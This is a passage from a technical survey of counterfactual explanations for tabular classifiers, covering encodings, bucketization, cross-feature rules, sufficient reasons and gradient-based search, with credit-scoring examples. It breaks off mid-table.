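All zeros is now a valid vector, so banning the six pairs of 1s is enough. Flipping a single value can also be coherent, but only if it changes the category to or from the reference category. That change has a distance of 1, measured as the sum of absolute differences, while a change between any other two categories has a distance of 2. The reference category is therefore closer to the other categories than they are to each other, even though whoever prepared the data chose it arbitrarily.

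Russell uses a related encoding for features that contain either an ordinary number or a special code giving the reason there is no number. In the credit data, for example, the number of months since the last delinquency can take the codes −7, −8 and −9. One column stores the number, and three more indicate the codes. Fifteen months becomes (15,0,0,0), and the code −7 becomes (0,1,0,0), with a fixed value, here 0, in place of the number. A vector is coherent if it has a permitted number and no code, or one code and the fixed value. The vector (15,1,0,0) is incoherent because it has both a number of months and a code.

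This encoding turns the 23 features into 56 columns. Eleven of the features can each be either a number or one of three codes, so Russell estimates that running a separate search for every possible setting, as Wachter and colleagues did for race, would take about 4¹¹, or four million, searches. Solvers that accept the rule as a constraint avoid these separate searches.

Some of Russell's results also show that a coherent counterfactual is not always useful. In one, the outcome would have been good if the applicant's external risk estimate had been 72 instead of −9, the code for having no credit bureau record. This is useful because the applicant learns that the missing record was the problem. In another, the value for how much of their available credit an applicant uses changes from 62 to −9. This is just as coherent, but it amounts to recommending that the applicant have no record.

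**Thermometer encoding.** For ordered values, each column can say whether the value has reached a threshold. With the thresholds 64, 71, 76 and 81, a score of 65 becomes (1,0,0,0) and a score of 81 becomes (1,1,1,1). The 1s must form an unbroken run from the left, as the liquid does in a thermometer. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) writes this as xⱼ ≥ xⱼ₊₁, meaning that each column is at least as large as the next. The coherent set is

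{(0,0,0,0), (1,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (1,1,1,0), (1,1,1,1)}

The vector (0,1,0,0) is incoherent because any score that is at least 71 is also at least 64. Moving to a neighboring interval flips one column, and going from 65 to 81 flips three. The sum of absolute differences is therefore the number of steps between intervals, while Euclidean distance is the square root of that number, which makes long moves look relatively short.

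Thermometer encoding doesn't change which risk predictions a model like Chen and colleagues' can make. An equivalent model could start from the 1.799 points for the lowest interval and give the column "at least 64" a weight of −0.782, which leaves 1.017 for the next interval. The two models would make the same prediction for every applicant, but the distances between applicants would differ between the two encodings, which is another reason to measure distance on the original features.

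A method can respect order without this encoding. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) represents ordered values with one-hot columns sorted by rank, so that further rules can require a value to move in only one direction. Bertossi treats the intervals as unordered and mentions rules about their order as a possible extension.

Some features can take several values at once. An applicant may have any combination of a mortgage, a car loan, a student loan, card debt and a business loan. With one column for each type of debt, the coherent set is all 32 vectors in {0,1}⁵, and (0,0,0,0,0) describes someone with no debts. Flipping any one entry gives another coherent vector. Imposing the exactly-one rule here would wrongly exclude everyone with two kinds of debt. The web pages that Martens and Provost studied are encoded the same way, with a column for each word.

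Changing the meaning of one column can change which vectors are coherent. If the business-loan column were a "no debts" column instead, it would have to be 1 exactly when the other four are 0. That would leave 16 coherent vectors, one for people without debts and 15 for the possible selections of one or more of the four types of debt. The data alone may not be enough to determine which rule applies. If nobody in a sample has two 1s, the combination may be impossible or just rare.

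### Labels for impossible vectors

A classifier returns a label for an incoherent vector because it only does arithmetic on the numbers it receives. For (0,1,0,0,1), which puts the score in both [64,71) and [81,∞), Chen and colleagues' model adds 1.017 and −1.094 to get −0.077. A decision tree that tests the last column first can treat the applicant as someone with a score of at least 81 without testing the second column.

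The classifier outputs a label for (0,1,0,0,1), but that label does not correspond to any decision about a person. The bank encodes each application before classifying it, and a correct encoder never outputs this vector. The training data contained no such vector either, so nothing in training tested how the classifier handles it. The vector also cannot be turned back into advice, because the applicant's score would have to be both 65 and 81.

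Moreover, two classifiers can agree on every possible applicant and still disagree on impossible ones. Suppose someone adds 2 to the points for each of the five intervals and subtracts 2 from the total. Every coherent vector has exactly one 1, so it gains 2 points and loses them again, and no applicant's risk changes. The incoherent vectors do change:

| Vector | Original points | Points after the adjustment |
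|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0,0,0), a score of 65 | 1.017 | 1.017 |
| (0,0,0,0,1), a score of 81 | −1.094 | −1.094 |
| (0,0,0,0,0), no score | 0 | −2 |
| (0,1,0,0,1), two scores | −0.077 | 1.923 |

Having two scores looks slightly safer than having none under the original points, but much riskier after the adjustment. The bank would make the same decisions with either version, so a counterfactual based on one of these vectors depends on a detail that doesn't affect applicants.

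## Bucketization and changes between intervals

A coherent vector places the applicant's risk score in exactly one interval but does not record where in that interval the score lies. Whether this matters depends on the classifier's input. Some classifiers take the intervals themselves, while others take raw numbers, which are grouped into intervals only during the search for counterfactuals.

### Classifiers that read intervals

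The credit model receives only the interval that a score falls in. Scores of 64, 65 and 70 all become (0,1,0,0,0), so raising a score from 65 to 70 cannot change any decision. A search can therefore test just the other four intervals, rather than every raw score, without missing a counterfactual.

An applicant whose score rises from 70 to 71 moves between the same two intervals as one whose score rises from 64 to 71. Both go from (0,1,0,0,0) to (0,0,1,0,0), but the first needs one more point and the second needs seven. The intervals are enough to determine whether a change reverses the decision, but measuring the size of the change requires the raw scores.

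When a vector is turned back into advice, the smallest sufficient increase ends at the lower bound of the new interval, so a move to [71,76) requires a score of 71. Strictly, the vector supports only the advice "between 71 and 75", because a higher score falls into another interval. "At least 71" is correct if the higher intervals also lead to approval. They do in Bertossi and colleagues' version of the credit model, because they trained it under monotonicity constraints, which prevent a higher risk score from increasing the predicted risk. The advice for the applicant with a score of 65 is therefore "at least 81".

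Without such a constraint, both bounds of an interval matter. If a bank's model favors people with 10 to 20 past loans over those with fewer or more, "at least 10" would mislead someone who then took out 25.

### Searches that group raw values

When a classifier reads raw numbers, a search may still group them so that it has fewer values to try. It then has to choose one number to stand for each interval. Vo and colleagues use the midpoint. They divide a feature's range, from a to b, into c equal intervals and represent the k-th interval by

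a + (2k − 1)(b − a) / (2c)

For scores from 0 to 100 and five intervals, the midpoints are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

The label for an interval's midpoint may not hold for the rest of the interval. Suppose a bank's classifier takes raw scores as input and approves everyone with 73 or more. The midpoint of [71,76) is 73.5, so the search reports that moving to this interval reverses the decision. But the bank would still refuse an applicant who raised their score to 71. If approval started at 74 instead, the classifier would refuse the midpoint, and the search would reject the interval even though scores of 74 and 75 would be approved.

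A second check catches the false success. If a higher score never turns an approval into a rejection, submitting the record with a score of 71, the lower bound, is enough, because approval there implies approval throughout the interval. Otherwise the check has to cover every value in the interval, and every combination of values if several features change. The missed success is harder to notice because the search returns nothing to check. Narrower intervals make a missed success less likely.

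Vo and colleagues report that all their counterfactuals were valid on four data sets. The records they tested contained midpoints, so this result does not establish validity across whole intervals. Using midpoints can also violate a constraint on the direction of change. To stop a person's age from falling, the method makes all lower age intervals extremely unlikely. But the person's own interval remains available, and any feature selected for change takes the midpoint of its interval. Taken literally, the formulas allow a 58-year-old in the interval from 50 to 60 to become 55.

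Some methods return a range as the explanation, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares four of them. LORE and LEWIS do not guarantee that every record in the range gets the new label. RFOCSE is too slow in its basic form for classifiers that combine a reasonable number of decision trees, and its faster version lacks this guarantee. FACET provides the guarantee and runs efficiently.

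### What the order of the intervals adds

One-hot encoding loses the order of intervals, such as the fact that [76,81) lies just below [81,∞). If raising a value into either interval would reverse a decision, a search that counts changed features ranks the two equally and may return [81,∞) when [76,81) is enough. With the order restored, the search can choose the closer interval and merge the two into "at least 76".

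Ordering the intervals also reduces the number of queries. If raising the value never makes the classifier's output less favorable, a search can start at the middle interval and discard half of the remaining intervals after each query. Finding the lowest interval that gives the desired outcome among 500 then takes about nine queries instead of several hundred.

The loss is greater when one explanation has to cover a group of people. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) looks for a single shift that changes the labels of many records at once. The method adds the shift to the one-hot columns and takes the largest entry as the new category. For example, adding (0,0,0,0,1.5) to (0,1,0,0,0) gives (0,1,0,0,1.5), which becomes the fifth category. The paper proves that any given shift moves everyone whose category changes into the same category.

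This is reasonable for occupations, but no shift of this kind can express "move up one interval", which would move people from [64,71) to [71,76) and those from [71,76) to [76,81). If the score stays a number, adding a few points to everyone's score has roughly this effect.

### Where to place the cuts

Two common ways to form intervals use only the feature's values. Equal-width cuts give every interval the same length, and equal-frequency cuts give every interval the same number of people. Supervised cuts also use the labels, so they can be placed where the classifier's decision changes.

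Suppose ten people have incomes of £18,000, £20,000, £22,000, £24,000, £26,000, £28,000, £30,000, £34,000, £60,000 and £200,000, and the bank approves anyone who earns £27,000 or more. To advise the person who earns £22,000, a search tests the mean income in each of the other intervals and recommends the lower bound of the nearest interval whose mean would be approved.

| Method | Cuts | Mean tested | Advice | Result |
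|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, five intervals | £54,400, £90,800, £127,200, £163,600 | £60,000 | at least £54,400 | works, but asks for twice the necessary income |
| Equal frequency, five intervals | £21,000, £25,000, £29,000, £47,000 | £27,000 | at least £25,000 | fails for incomes from £25,000 up to £27,000 |
| Supervised, two intervals | £27,000 | £70,400 | at least £27,000 | exact |

Equal-width cuts do badly here because one high income stretches the range and leaves eight people in the first interval. Equal-frequency cuts follow the distribution of incomes, but their top interval runs from £47,000 to £200,000. The supervised cut is exact because it coincides with the bank's threshold. In practice, the threshold for one feature usually depends on the others. If the threshold is £40,000 for people with debts, the search also needs a cut there.

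The thresholds in a decision tree give exact interval boundaries for every input. A tree compares each feature with fixed thresholds, so its output cannot change between one threshold and the next. Suppose one tree in an ensemble tests whether a score is at least 64 and at least 76, and another tests whether it is at least 71. These thresholds create four intervals: below 64, 64 to 70, 71 to 75, and 76 or more. Changing the score within an interval does not change the path through either tree. A search can therefore use any value in an interval to represent the whole interval, and solvers for tree ensembles take advantage of this.

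The drawback is that a large ensemble can have many thresholds. *Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis* (Piccialli, Romero Morales and Salvatore, 2022) uses counterfactuals to find the important ones. A counterfactual that makes the smallest change stops just past the point where the label flips, so its new values mark the classifier's thresholds. The method computes a counterfactual for each training record that the classifier labels correctly, collects the thresholds, and lets the user decide how many to keep. It then trains a small decision tree on the resulting intervals as a readable approximation of the original classifier.

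When only some thresholds are kept, two records with different labels can fall into the same intervals, and any classifier that uses only the intervals must get one of them wrong. The inconsistency rate, a standard measure of the quality of a set of thresholds, is the share of records that must be misclassified for this reason.

The choice of cuts also affects any limit on how many intervals a change may cross. *AdViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for inspecting classifiers. The tool's search moves values from interval to interval and stops at such a limit. With a limit of two, the tool could not propose raising our applicant's score from 65 to 81, which is three intervals away. It could do so if [71,76) and [76,81) were a single interval.

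### The credit and card-fraud experiments

In 2020, Bertossi and colleagues tested explanations on bucketized data in two experiments, the first on the FICO credit data. They removed 588 applicants whose values were all missing and set aside 1,975 of the rest for testing. Chen and colleagues' original model used overlapping intervals, so one score could fall into several of them and produce several explanations. Bertossi and colleagues made the intervals disjoint, so each of the 23 features has a single 1 among the 165 binary columns.

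They compared three rankings of features for the 1,020 applicants whom the classifier labeled high-risk: the model's built-in explanation, their own Resp score, which averages over a feature's possible new values, and SHAP. SHAP starts from the average label in the data and reveals the applicant's values one feature at a time. After each step, it averages the labels of the records that match every value revealed so far and credits the change in this average to the latest feature. A feature's SHAP score is its average credit over all orders of the features.

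The built-in explanation attributed the refusal of the applicant with a risk score of 61 to late payments, although raising the score to 81 reversed the decision. But the built-in explanation and Resp most often ranked the same feature first, the number of months since the last credit inquiry. SHAP never ranked it first. Good and bad outcomes in the test data were about equally common at any given value of this feature, so revealing it first barely changed the average.

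The lists of top features do not support the description of Resp in the paper's introduction as very close to the built-in explanation. Bertossi and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.276 for Resp and the built-in explanation, and 0.263 for Resp and SHAP. Two lists of four features have a coefficient of 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two. Resp produced no explanation for 101 applicants because the experiment allowed at most one other feature to change first.

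The second experiment tested the effect of the number of buckets. It used 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, each with 30 numerical features. The classifier was a logistic regression that took the raw values as input, and only the explanation methods used buckets. Bertossi and colleagues put the same number of values in every bucket and represented each bucket by the mean of its values. They explained the 846 test transactions that the classifier had marked as fraud. Most of these must have been false alarms, since the test set was a random tenth of the data and would contain only about 49 frauds.

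The number of buckets had opposite effects on the running times of the two methods:

| Buckets per feature | Resp | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 4 minutes | not reported |
| 100 | not reported | unfinished after 24 hours |
| 500 | about 11 hours | over 16 hours |
| 8,000 | not reported | 17 minutes |

Resp slows down as the number of buckets grows because it sometimes has to change two features together. Each pair of features has 100 combinations of values with ten buckets, but 250,000 with 500. SHAP speeds up because it can stop revealing features once all the matching records have the same label. With 8,000 buckets, the test data have fewer than four transactions per bucket on average, so SHAP can stop almost immediately.

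The same shortage of matching records makes SHAP less informative. As the number of buckets grew, SHAP's top rankings spread more evenly over the features. The distribution of Resp's top features stayed very consistent between 10 and 500 buckets, so the extra hours of computation changed little.

This stability is partly due to the classifier. As one feature rises, the output of a logistic regression moves in only one direction, so the values that flip the label all lie on one side of a threshold. Using bucket means can give the wrong label only in the bucket that contains the threshold. For fixed values of the other features, the share of values that flip the label is therefore off by at most 1/10 with ten buckets and 1/500 with 500. This bound is not guaranteed for a classifier whose label can flip back and forth as the feature rises. Because the result concerns which features came first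 across all 846 transactions, it also does not establish that each transaction kept its top feature, or that a change that works at a bucket's mean works throughout the bucket.

With 500 buckets, the top four features from Resp and SHAP had one or two in common for 84% of transactions and none for 10.5%. In the published version of the paper, Bertossi and colleagues instead say that 85% of transactions had at least two in common. That would make the average Jaccard coefficient at least 0.28, but they report 0.22, so the 84% figure is more likely to be right.

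### Codes for missing values

In the credit data, each of the codes for missing information (−7, −8 and −9) has its own bucket. The codes need separate buckets because they are not quantities. If a method treated −9 as a number, an applicant without a score would appear to have an extremely low one. Averaging −9 with real scores would also produce a bucket mean that does not represent any applicant.

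A counterfactual that replaces a number with one of these codes can be coherent and still be poor advice. A move from 65 to −9 changes one feature and two columns, just like a move to 81, so a search for the smallest change can return either. In the feature for months since the last late payment, a code can mean that the applicant has never paid late, which is a good sign but impossible for someone who already has.

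One remedy is to forbid changes from a number to a code. Changes from a code to a number can still be allowed, although "at least 81" is weak advice for someone without a score, who can't know what their first score will be. Resp needs similar care because it averages over all the values in the data, including the codes. A feature can therefore score highly because losing information would flip the label.

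Many classifiers cannot read such codes, so someone has to replace them with estimates before classifying the record. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) explains how this can go wrong. Suppose a classifier gives the desired label when two values add up to at least 4. A person's true values are 1 and 1, but the first is missing and is estimated as 2. Raising the second value from 1 to 2 appears to be enough, because 2 + 2 = 4. But the true total is then 1 + 2 = 3, which is too low for the desired label.

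Leofante and colleagues removed values from four data sets, filled the gaps with estimates, and ran ten counterfactual methods on the completed records. Nine always found a counterfactual valid for the completed record. When the researchers applied the recommended changes to the true records, the median success rate with one value missing was 71% for ordinary methods and 86% for methods designed to withstand small changes in the classifier or the data. With three values missing, the rates fell to 59% and 70%. A classifier that treats "missing" as a bucket avoids this problem because its input contains no estimates.

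### How people understand intervals and categories

Intervals might also make explanations easier to understand. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, suggest that people may find it easier to follow advice to change a credit score "from bad to good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. They tested the underlying idea with 127 people and a simulated app that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The app used two categorical features (gender and whether the stomach was full) and three numerical ones (weight, units of alcohol and duration of drinking).

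Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 drivers and received feedback after each. One group also saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit after 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw causal explanations ("because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only the result. Everyone then judged 40 new drivers without feedback, and each question specified which feature to consider.

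Accuracy rose between the two phases for the categorical features but not for the numerical ones. Over both phases, the group given counterfactuals was right 63.6% of the time, and the group given no explanations 59.0%. The advantage of categorical features did not depend on the type of explanation. People seem to have learned those features more easily through practice, so the experiment does not show that rewriting a numerical explanation in categories would teach them more.

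The number of possible values may matter more than whether a feature is numerical. The test materials contained 60 durations, 36 weights, four amounts of alcohol, and two values for each categorical feature. Accuracy in the second phase rose as the number of values fell. This result is encouraging for a risk score with five intervals, although all the evidence comes from one task. Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024) continued this work in *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*.

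Converting numbers to categories after the search can erase the change an explanation describes. Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, labeled each value "high" or "low" depending on whether it was above the median. With a median weight of 94 kg, a change from 100 to 115 kg becomes "high" to "high". When they required the label of every changed feature to change too, they could explain about 39% of cases on average across seven data sets. Requiring at least one label to change raised this to about 80%.

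Their alternative is to call the new value "higher" or "lower" than the old one, which always preserves the direction of the change. They measured how many cases each version covered and how far its counterfactuals were from the originals, but didn't test either version on people. "Higher" is also of little use to a loan applicant, who needs to know how much higher.

A range with numerical bounds keeps that information. VanNostrand and colleagues asked 252 people to act as loan applicants and gave them either single-point counterfactuals or ranges, presented as numbers, sentences or graphics. Participants who saw ranges answered more questions about the decisions correctly, felt they understood the system better and were more confident in their answers. The format affected how quickly participants answered but not how well they understood. Part of the advantage of ranges probably comes from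 the extra information they contain, since a single point doesn't show what happens at other values. The ranges in this study came from FACET, so every value in them was certain to change the decision.

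## Rules that link several features

Every value in a record can be possible on its own while the combination is impossible. "Not employed" is a possible job status and 40 is a possible number of working hours per week, but nobody has both. The constraints on one-hot columns and intervals each apply within a single feature, so they do not exclude this combination.

Bertossi uses the tennis classifier to show how a rule linking features affects the search for counterfactuals. On a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind, the label is "yes". It changes to "no" if humidity rises to high, or if the day becomes rainy with strong wind. Both changes are minimal by set inclusion. In a region where rain and strong wind never occur together, only the change in humidity remains.

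### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Formula | A record that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden combination | not (outlook = rain and wind = strong) | a rainy day with strong wind |
| Implication | hours ≤ 168 × employed | not employed, 40 hours a week |
| Total | LDL + HDL = total cholesterol | LDL 120, HDL 70, total 180 |
| Nested counts | n₉₀ ≤ n₆₀ ≤ n | two accounts 90 days late, but only one 60 days late |

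**Implications.** In the formula, "employed" is 1 or 0, and 168 is the number of hours in a week. Someone without a job must therefore work zero hours. The reverse does not hold, since an employee on leave may also work zero hours. Any implication can be rewritten as a set of forbidden combinations, but this one would need 168, one for each whole number of hours above zero.

An implication can also require a second change instead of ruling out the first. In another of Bertossi's examples, a moving company's classifier rejects Mary, who is 28, weighs 160 pounds and can lift heavy loads. Changing her gender to male reverses the decision. Suppose that, under a rule, men under 70 who weigh over 100 pounds count as able to lift. Mary is already listed as able to lift, so only her gender changes. If she were not, changing her gender would also change her lifting ability, and either change could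 be the reason for a new label.

**Totals.** When one feature is the sum of others, none of them can change alone, as with the columns of a one-hot group. If LDL cholesterol falls by 20, the total must fall by 20 or HDL must rise by 20. A method that counts changed features therefore counts at least two changes, even if the person has lowered only LDL.

**Nested counts.** A credit file may list how many accounts a person has (n), how many were ever at least 60 days late (n₆₀) and how many were ever at least 90 days late (n₉₀). Every account in the last group is also in the other two. If n₆₀ is 3 and n₉₀ is 2, a search can lower n₆₀ to 2 without changing n₉₀, but lowering n₆₀ to 1 requires lowering n₉₀ as well.

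### Where the rules come from

Rules about totals and nested counts follow from what the features mean, so a good data dictionary is enough to find them. Rules about local weather need an expert. Software can supply some of the simpler rules. PyXAI, a Python library that explains tree-based classifiers, uses sets of rules called domain theories. According to its documentation page *Theories*, these come either from experts or from the nature of the data. For example, if the user declares that a score is a numerical feature, then any score of at least 76 must also be at least 71. Such links are common because, as *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) points out, the conditions in a decision tree are usually not independent when they come from numerical or categorical features.

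A third source of rules is the data. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, mine a data set for rules that hold without exception. Their method removes the labels, picks one value of one feature, and looks for the shortest combinations of other values that always occur with it. It repeats this for other values and features. From six people in a census data set, it derives the rules that every husband is married and that every married man is a husband.

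A combination of feature values that is missing from the data may be rare rather than impossible. If one person in 1,000 has it, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody who does. Yu and colleagues' illustration includes the rule that a man who does not live in a family is separated. Only one of the six people in the sample is such a man, and he is separated. The rule fits the sample, but it would rule out every divorced man who lives alone.

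Larger samples reduce the problem but do not remove it. Across 62 data sets, the method found an average of about 2,100 rules per data set. All of them fit the training data perfectly, and on average a rule held for 99% of new records. But if each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of new records, the average new record breaks 20 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual people, and the search would then treat their real circumstances as impossible.

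Yu and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do badly on separate test data. They also find which rules an explanation relies on by removing each rule in turn and checking whether the explanation still holds. A person can then reject an explanation that relies on a doubtful rule.

### Forbidding records or adjusting probabilities

The simplest way to apply a rule is to forbid every intervention that produces a record breaking it. This is enough for a search that returns counterfactuals. Scores such as COUNTER and Resp average over random values, so they also need probabilities. Bertossi proposes changing the probabilities so that impossible records have probability zero.

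His example is the rule that nobody aged 20 or under has an overdraft above $50,000. If χ stands for the rule and E for any set of records, the new probability of E is

P(E | χ) = P(E and χ) / P(χ)

Suppose 80% of customers are over 20, 10% have a large overdraft, and the two features are independent. The combination the rule excludes, a customer aged 20 or under with a large overdraft, then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Conditioning on the rule removes this 2% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.98.

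| Age | Large overdraft | Before | After | If 80% and 10% are exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 20 | no | 72% | 73.47% | 70% |
| over 20 | yes | 8% | 8.16% | 10% |
| 20 or under | no | 18% | 18.37% | 20% |
| 20 or under | yes | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Conditioning lowers the share of customers with a large overdraft from 10% to 8.16% and raises the share over 20 from 80% to 81.6%. If the bank had counted its customers and found that exactly 80% were over 20 and 10% had a large overdraft, the adjusted shares would be wrong. All the customers with large overdrafts would have to be over 20, which gives the percentages in the last column. The error comes from assuming that age and overdraft size are independent, which the rule contradicts. If the probabilities are instead the frequencies of whole records in a sample that obeys the rule, conditioning changes nothing.

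The effect on a score depends on the person. For a 19-year-old without a large overdraft, one random draw in ten would produce a large overdraft before conditioning but none would afterward, so the COUNTER score for this feature is zero. For a 40-year-old, the chance of drawing a large overdraft is still one in ten, because 8.16 is a tenth of 81.63.

Forbidding and conditioning can give different results when Resp changes another feature first. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week, and Resp changes "employed" to 0 before scoring the hours. A ban on impossible records blocks this step, because the record would combine 40 hours with no job. Conditioning alone allows it and then draws the only possible number of hours, zero. But Resp also requires the intermediate record to keep the original label, so the score would depend on how the classifier labels an impossible record. Bertossi leaves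 an experimental comparison of the two approaches to future work.

### Interventions on features tied by definition

A counterfactual that lowers a person's total cholesterol by 20 must also specify how the parts of that total change. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends the variables and equations of Halpern and Pearl to cover such cases. Standard causal models allow an intervention to set every variable at once, even to impossible combinations such as an LDL of 120, an HDL of 70 and a total of 180. Beckers and colleagues add a set of allowed states and require any solution of the equations to be in it.

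The simplest example gives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, with the constraint F = 1.8C + 32. The weather determines C, which is 35, and a vulnerable patient suffers heatstroke if C is at least 40. Setting C to 40 changes F to 104 and the patient suffers heatstroke, as expected. Setting F to 104 does not work, because the equation for C still gives 35, and no allowed state combines 35°C with 104°F. With no state left to check, every statement about the result is trivially true, including that the patient does not suffer heatstroke.

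Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, so that only the constraints determine its value. If C is disconnected and F is set to 104, C becomes 40 and the patient suffers heatstroke. Disconnecting a variable amounts to trying every value in its range and keeping those the constraints allow.

For cholesterol, the choice of which variable to disconnect matters medically. The full model has three parts, HDL, LDL and VLDL (very low-density lipoprotein), which add up to the total. LDL contributes to plaque in the arteries, while HDL helps to clear it. Suppose a patient has an HDL of 50, an LDL of 120 and a VLDL of 30, and an intervention lowers the total from 200 to 180:

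- If only LDL is disconnected, it falls to 100, and plaque decreases.
- If only HDL is disconnected, it falls to 30, and plaque increases.
- If all three are disconnected, any values that add up to 180 are possible, and the effect on plaque is undetermined.

Beckers and colleagues call the last case an ambiguous intervention, a term they take from Spirtes and Scheines. A counterfactual that mentions only the total is ambiguous in the same way. The classifier may approve one way of reaching 180 and reject another, so a useful explanation has to specify the parts.

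### Shorter reasons and larger counterfactuals

Rules also affect explanations that list what was enough for a decision instead of what would reverse it. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of a record's values that guarantees its label whatever values the other features take. Darwiche and Hirth developed a theory of such reasons in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Any change that reverses the label must alter at least one value in every sufficient reason, because a sufficient reason left intact would still guarantee the original label.

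In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) require a sufficient reason to guarantee the decision only for possible records. In their example, a company's classifier selects graduates for interviews based on the courses they took. One graduate took probability and artificial intelligence, but not logic or knowledge representation. Without rules linking the courses, the only sufficient reason is that she took probability and artificial intelligence and did not take logic. With the rule that probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, the reason no longer needs to mention probability.

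To compute these reasons, Gorji and Rubin treat every impossible record as if it had the label being explained, so that it can never count against a reason. The classifier's actual labels for impossible records therefore make no difference. Giving these records the opposite label produces the longest reasons, because each reason must then also rule out every impossible record.

Every sufficient reason found without rules provably contains one that is sufficient with them, so adding rules never makes the shortest reason longer. The smallest counterfactual change, by contrast, can stay the same or grow, because a rule can remove candidate changes but never add any.

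The separated man in Yu and colleagues' example shows how. The classifier predicts a low income for him and a high income for anyone who is married, so changing his marital status is enough. With the rule that men outside a family are separated, he must also become a husband. (This also needs the rule that husbands are married, which Yu and colleagues leave out of the example. Without it, changing him to a husband would be enough, even if he stayed separated.)

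Yu and colleagues measured both effects with their mined rules. For an ensemble of decision trees that predicts income, the shortest sufficient reason fell from 5.02 to 2.84 features on average, while the smallest counterfactual change grew from 1.10 to 2.13 features. On loan data, the reasons barely shortened, from 1.99 to 1.80 features, but the changes roughly doubled, from 1.00 to 2.04. Some of this growth may be due to mined rules that are false.

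A rule can even leave a feature with no role in any counterfactual. Suppose a classifier reports whether the sum of three binary features, a, b and c, is odd or even. Changing any one of them flips the label. If a rule requires a and b to be equal, they can only change together, which never affects whether the sum is odd, so the label flips only when c changes.

Shortening a reason can also make it apply to fewer cases. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on data from patients with head injuries. For one patient with a favorable predicted outcome, the reason found without rules had four conditions, two of which were "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". The one-hot rule allowed a reason with three conditions, in which "in age group 1" replaced these two. This reason applies to fewer patients, and Gorji and Rubin return both.

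In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) argue for keeping only the more general reason. They consider a classifier that gives a positive label to anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both sufficient reasons, but the second adds nothing because the first covers everyone it covers. The number of such extra reasons can be very large. Suppose a classifier reads only one feature, which is 1 exactly when at least ten of twenty other features are 1. If all twenty are 1, any ten of them form a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 reasons besides the one feature the classifier reads.

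Their remedy is to drop a reason if another one covers all the same possible records and more. This is harder to compute. Checking that a set of values guarantees the label is co-NP-complete, which is roughly as hard as an NP-complete problem. Checking that no more general set also guarantees it belongs to a class that most computer scientists believe is even harder.

With black-box access, even the simpler check may require submitting every possible record. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define reasons that only have to hold in a sample. A computer can find these in polynomial time. Using a sample is equivalent to adding a rule that only the sampled records are possible, so it repeats the mistake of treating rare records as impossible. In a sample without a platypus, "it feeds its young milk" can be a sufficient reason to call a mouse a mammal, and "it lays eggs" a sufficient reason to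 say that an eagle is not one. Both reasons apply to a platypus, but they support opposite answers.

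## Approximate search with gradients, sampling and evolution

Rules exclude some records, but a method must still search the rest for a counterfactual. Trying every combination of values becomes too slow once several features have to change, so many methods test only some of the possible records. They return the best counterfactual they find, which may not be the nearest. They also differ in how they keep encoded features coherent, and in some, repairing a valid counterfactual can make it invalid.

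### Following the gradient

Gradient descent can be used to minimize Wachter and colleagues' sum of a penalty for missing the target and a distance from the original record. It starts from a record and calculates how a tiny change in each input would affect the sum. It then moves all the inputs a short way in the direction that lowers the sum fastest, and repeats from the new position.

Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and has a predicted risk of 0.7. Each extra £1,000 lowers the risk by 0.02, and the bank approves anyone with a risk of 0.5 or less, so an income of £40,000 is enough. If the median absolute deviation of income is £10,000, the sum for a raise of r thousand pounds is

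λ · (0.2 − 0.02r)² + r/10

With λ = 50, the slope of the sum at r = 0 is −0.3, so raising the income lowers the sum. If each step increases r by five times the size of the slope, the first step adds £1,500 to the income and the second adds £1,200. The steps keep shrinking as the search approaches the minimum at r = 7.5, where the risk is 0.55 and the bank still refuses.

If λ is 12.5 or less, the search does not move. For larger λ, the minimum is at r = 10 − 125/λ, which approaches £40,000 as λ grows but never reaches it. A search that has to flip the label should therefore aim slightly beyond the threshold.

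Calculating exact slopes requires access to the classifier's internals. *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) uses the term "gray-box" for methods that are presented as needing only outputs but rely on the classifier's code. With only black-box access, a search can estimate each slope by changing one input slightly and resubmitting the record. For the credit model's 165 columns, this takes 165 extra queries per step. The estimates are useless for a decision tree, whose output is flat between thresholds, and for any classifier that returns only a label.

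### How rounding undoes a counterfactual

Gradient descent also puts fractions into one-hot columns. Suppose a feature has the categories A, B and C, which add 0, 1 and 3 to a score of −1, and an applicant is approved if the score is positive. Only C leads to approval, because A gives −1 and B gives 0. An applicant in category A starts at (1,0,0), and the search shifts weight toward C, which raises the score fastest.

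At (0.6, 0, 0.4), the score is 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2, so the classifier approves the applicant. The search then has to turn the mixture into a real category. Projection onto the nearest category sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. This returns the applicant to category A, and the classifier denies them again.

| Vector | Score | Label | Nearest category | Label after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
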